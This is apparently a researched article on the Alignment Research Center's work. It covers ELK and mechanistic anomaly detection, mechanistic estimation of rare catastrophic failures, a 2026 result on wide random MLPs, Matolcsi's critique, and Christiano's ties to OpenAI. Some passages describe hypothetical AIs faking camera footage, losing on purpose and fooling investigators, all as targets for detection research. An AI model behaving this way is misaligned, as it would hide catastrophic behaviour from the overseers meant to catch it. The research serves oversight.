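David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, recalled that the theory and evaluations teams did completely separate work and shared an organisation only for convenience, until the evaluations team, ARC Evals, became METR. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that, by November 2026, Christiano had cited a METR finding in explaining his growing alarm about AI.

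### From ELK to formal explanations

In the ELK problem, camera footage can look fine whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the camera. ARC next proposed finding the reason the footage usually looks fine. If new footage looks fine but the usual reason doesn't apply, something may be wrong, even if nobody can see what. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection, and it requires explanations precise enough for a computer to use.

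In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for such explanations in the way mathematicians reason without proof. The reasoner presumes independence except where someone points out a connection. One example is estimating how common twin primes are, which are pairs of primes two apart. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If a number's being prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, about one number in 190 would begin a pair. But the two are connected, since if one is odd the other is too. Allowing for connections like this raises the estimate to about one in 145.

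ARC hoped to write arguments like this in a formal language and apply them to neural networks, which are also large calculations. It bet that surprising facts about calculations nearly always have a reason, and that the reason is not much longer than the fact. Some outsiders took up the idea. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposed a type of neural network as a test case for one of ARC's formal versions of the idea.

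### Why running the model is not enough

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million runs. A developer who runs it a million times should expect to see about one case, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. As a fraction of the true rate, the typical error of an estimate made this way is about:

1 ÷ √(number of runs × failure rate)

If a model fails about once in a million runs, a million runs will produce about one failure on average, so the relative error in the estimated failure rate is about 1 ÷ √1, or 100%. To get within roughly 10%, the developer needs about a hundred failures, which takes a hundred million runs. If billions of people will use the model for years, the developer may need to rule out failures far rarer than one in a million.

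Neyman explained how to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe with fewer runs in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025. If a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds once in a million runs, its probability is one in 10^18, and a developer would need about 10^18 runs to see it once. A developer who understands this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. The estimate would be rough, because each condition would occur only about once in a million runs.

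This example still uses some sampling. ARC ultimately wants mechanistic estimates, which are deduced from a network's structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked. Neyman imagined a network whose structure gives no reason to expect any output but 0, yet which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average output is 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0 until it had an explanation of why the network outputs 1. If an output of 1 meant good behaviour, the estimate would include the 100 good results without assuming that the network also behaves well on untested inputs.

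In 2025, ARC adopted the goal of matching or beating random sampling. Its "matching sampling principle" is a conjecture that, for any kind of network, a mechanistic method can be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. The method may use an explanation of the particular network, about as long as the network itself. People would not need to read the explanation, and probably couldn't. ARC also wants to find the explanation during training, using about as much computing as the training does. Neyman thought the principle was a significant step forward because ARC previously had no benchmark for when its estimates were good enough.

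The change also made ARC easier for outsiders to understand. Yearly "shallow reviews" of AI safety research followed Larks' series, but a visitor with a background in statistical physics saw the work up close in 2025 and described it in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*. The visitor had known ARC only for ELK, which made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments. Over two weeks in Berkeley, the visitor found instead that ARC ran much like a university computer science group, with researchers who spent their days arguing over combinatorics at a whiteboard. The visitor was enthusiastic but not a neutral observer, having been invited by Michael Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, and having worked on small projects for ARC.

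### A result, and how far it reaches

ARC's clearest success so far came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The researchers chose the weights at random and estimated the network's average output on random inputs.

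Their method starts with a statistical summary of the inputs: their averages, how much they vary and how they vary together. Without running the network, it then calculates how each layer changes this summary, through to the output. For more accuracy, it also tracks statistics that measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve.

For a network with n units in each layer, one run takes about n² operations, and an average error of ε requires about 1/ε² runs:

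- sampling: about n²/ε² operations
- ARC's best method: about n/ε² operations

The method therefore needs about 1/n as much computing as sampling, provided that the network is wide enough for its depth and the target error is small. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computing.

The test on rare events matters more for safety. Using about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network, Wu and colleagues' method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computing would have only about a 1% chance of producing such an event.

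With eight hidden layers, the method's most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is also often slower to run, because nobody has seriously tried to make it efficient on real hardware. Its biggest limit is that it relies on the weights being random, while every useful network is trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction: every network starts out random, and the much harder step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights.

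ARC's work on trained networks shows how hard that will be. It released a collection of tiny networks that do simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest AI models have trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. According to an excerpt from ARC's announcement on the podcast feed LessWrong (Curated & Popular), the largest network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32, and it had failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. In *AlgZoo*, ARC wrote that merely matching sampling on the 432-parameter network would be "a major research breakthrough".

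ARC has also asked outsiders for help. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate the outputs of random networks.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC because he no longer believed in its plan, and in spring 2025 he published three posts explaining why. He put the chance of the full plan working at about zero, and thought his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. ARC supported him in writing the posts.

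Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American political history, so anyone explaining the model has to accept the pairing as a plain fact about its training data. But a method that allows such facts might also allow "this model behaves well when people ask it to", and then it would explain nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi did not know where ARC would draw the line, and he noticed that ARC often postponed other hard questions until it had solved this one.

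A method could also fail by attempting to explain too much. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both. The method might then use up its computing on rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people.

Matolcsi also saw a danger in explaining things by their purpose. People can explain why there is food in the shops by saying that the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there. Someone could similarly say that the vault camera shows a diamond because the AI is competent and its goal is to make the camera show one. But that explanation fits an AI that fakes the footage as well as it fits one that guards the diamond.

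In June, Winer (2026) replied in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC's plan had changed and that Matolcsi's posts came out before much of what ARC now considers central. Under the new plan, ARC would record structure as it forms in a model during training and use the record to improve a mechanistic estimate of how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

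This is more definite than the plan Matolcsi criticised, but it doesn't remove his main worry. Winer said ARC still needs a way to handle real-world data, which is where facts like "Obama" after "Barack" come from. ARC also needs a precise definition of the behaviour to reward, and Winer admitted ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

Christiano answered the worry more directly after he returned to ARC. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC thought it might have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept without explanation only facts about outside data, preferably the simplest ones. A method that prefers simple facts could accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it should not accept that "this model always behaves well", because that claim is about as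 complicated as the model itself.

That distinction is plausible, but ARC has not yet tested it. Christiano acknowledged that it also makes the earlier part of the plan more ambitious. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed if one method could explain several small networks doing different tasks. ARC has not done this, and Christiano said that explaining the networks in its own collection would be a huge milestone.

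### Who runs ARC, and how independent is it?

Christiano joined the US government in 2024. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of advanced models for abilities that matter to national security. Jacob Hilton stayed at ARC and wrote its public research overview in October 2024. Christiano kept some involvement in ARC's research, as he and Hilton were joint senior authors of the May 2026 paper.

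On 4 August 2026, Christiano returned as executive director, and Hilton remained as vice president of research. Christiano kept working one day a week for the government at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer there. In *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, a discussion of the appointment, one reader quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that gives the committee formal power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

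The announcement includes a promise that, in his government job as a senior technical adviser, Christiano will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The promise does not cover his work at ARC, and he did not mention ARC in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He wrote there that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

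ARC is still a separate nonprofit, and its mathematics is public for anyone to check. It no longer tests OpenAI's models, which would now be a severe conflict of interest. METR does that kind of work instead, and Christiano has no role there, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. But calling ARC independent without mentioning that its director helps to oversee OpenAI would be misleading. Donors and readers have reason to keep this in mind when he or his staff discuss that company or its rivals.

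Some critics doubted that Christiano would speak freely. Under questioning in the same discussion, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which reportedly barred people from disparaging the company, and said that he owned no OpenAI shares. The agreement is a reason to give less weight to his friendly account of leaving OpenAI in 2021. But the board seat did not keep him from saying in November 2026 that OpenAI and other developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Patel (2026) noted when introducing the interview, *Paul Christiano*, that he was speaking as a private citizen.

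### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC's success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one side of the table, someone will eventually work out why. He thinks this very likely holds for neural networks too, because he sees them as more complicated than other computations but not fundamentally different.

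ARC is also betting that people can find those explanations with reasonable effort. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Developers now use automatic training to find far more complicated behaviour, and ARC hopes that it can find the explanations too. Christiano gives this less than even odds. He says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself.

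He used chess programs to illustrate success. ARC should be able to predict how often one program beats another by analysing the rules and both programs, using less computation than playing the games would take. If a program has learned to lose on purpose in certain positions, its predicted chance of winning should fall in those positions. Similarly, a developer could estimate how likely an investigation of an AI's actions would be to find something terribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when the AI starts trying to take over.

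This simple version would fail if the AI could also fool the investigators. That is the ELK problem again, and Christiano said ARC still has philosophical work to do on it. One reader also objected that nobody could tell from the network alone whether an AI is aligned, because that depends on what people want and on the circumstances. Even with a complete explanation, developers would still have to decide which behaviour counts as bad.

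Christiano's timetable is 6 to 12 months, so a failure could well be clear by August 2027. ARC may not have much longer than that. In his November interview, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down.
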